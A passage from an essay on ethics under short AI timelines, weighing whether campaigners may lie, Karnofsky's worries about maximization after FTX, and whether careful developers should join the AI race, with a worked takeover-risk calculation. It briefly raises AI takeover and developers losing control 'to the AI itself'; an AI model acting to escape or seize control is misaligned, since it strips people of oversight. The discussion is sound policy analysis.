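A short window weakens this reason for honesty. If everything is settled in 2031, being exposed as a liar in 2032 does a campaigner no harm, so someone who expects a short window has less to lose by lying. Other people can work this out too, and they have reason to distrust anyone who is honest only to protect their reputation. Those who expect a short window therefore need a commitment to the truth that doesn't depend on how much time is left.

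Karnofsky's *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) describes what might happen to a community without a commitment to honesty. Effective altruists try to do the most good, but they disagree deeply about what the good is, and it is unclear whether utilitarianism tells them to keep a promise that has become inconvenient. If 80% of them thought utilitarianism required honesty and 20% didn't, their community would have an unusual amount of deceit, and the honest majority might find honesty less worthwhile. Karnofsky values honesty partly because it is useful and partly for its own sake, and would be uneasy about an argument against it even if the reasoning seemed good.

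Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers because they were moderate in practice. Two months later FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Karnofsky has since become more worried. One commenter on the original post had argued that the opposite pressure is stronger, because people want to be liked and to live normal lives, and so may forget why doing more good matters. Both pressures can exist in one community, but a few people who go too far can do damage that thousands of overcautious people don't.

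Still, rules have exceptions in real emergencies. Nearly everyone would lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. Yudkowsky accepts this, and does not think the rules are right in themselves. He calls it "a dodge" to refuse to consider a case where one death would certainly save five lives, because any legal system has to accept some risk of jailing innocent people to catch the guilty.

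The lie to the murderer directly prevents an obvious danger, and the person who told it can admit it the next day. The researcher's exaggeration helps only if the public believes it, politicians act on it, the resulting law works and nobody ever admits the lie. Speeding through a red light with a dying passenger is much closer to the first case. A short deadline may leave less time to ask permission, but it doesn't reduce the number of uncertain steps between the exaggeration and any benefit.

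### Must careful developers stay in the race?

Companies that warn about AI cite the shortage of time to explain why they build it. Anthropic and others have argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. A leading company can study the most capable systems for dangers and has more influence over the rules governments write. If the window is short, a company that stops for two years may never get another chance at either.

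Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 25% if a careless company develops advanced AI first and 15% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has a 40% chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 21%. But another competitor may make everyone hurry, so joining helps only if the extra haste adds less than four percentage points to the risk. That limit would be higher if rivals copied the careful company's safety methods, and lower if the two companies' risks were closer together.

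The argument works only if the company matters a lot for safety and very little for the speed of AI progress. Its defenders can say that rivals would advance nearly as fast without the company. Yudkowsky agrees that a single departure would achieve little, because if Google's founders shut down its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. But an agreement among all the leading companies could make a difference, just as 10,000 campaigners might win a ban that one couldn't. So a company can stay in the race for now while promising to stop if the others do.

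Yudkowsky rejects the search for a safer company. According to The Decoder, he told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that the law should treat all the companies alike. If nobody can yet control superintelligence, he is right that the winner's good intentions hardly matter. The example's risks of 15% for the careful company and 25% for the careless one would then be closer together, or both near 100%. People who put the risk much lower have more reason to care who wins.

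The argument is also suspect because the people who make it can gain wealth and fame by acting on it. *Managing risks while trying to do good* adds the subtler problem that people often win admiration for trying to do good before anyone has seen the results. Rivals can make the same argument. Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether our enemies could also appeal to a supreme emergency. If three companies each join the race because they believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three speed up the race.

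The scientists who started the American atomic bomb project had a better excuse than most. Walzer says they pressed President Roosevelt to match German research. Many were refugees from Europe who knew what a Nazi victory would mean. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress, which ended their emergency. By then they had largely finished the work, and they had no control over its use. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which in Walzer's view had never posed a threat like that of the Nazis. Albert Einstein said he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail.

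AI developers could lose control of what they build in the same way, to a government, to investors or to the AI itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that anyone who pleads necessity must also try to change the circumstances that create it. A developer that says competition leaves it no choice should therefore support binding limits on every company, including itself. Anthropic's calls for legislation count in its favour on this point. The developer should also say in advance what evidence would make it stop, because otherwise it can always justify continuing by pointing to another rival close behind.
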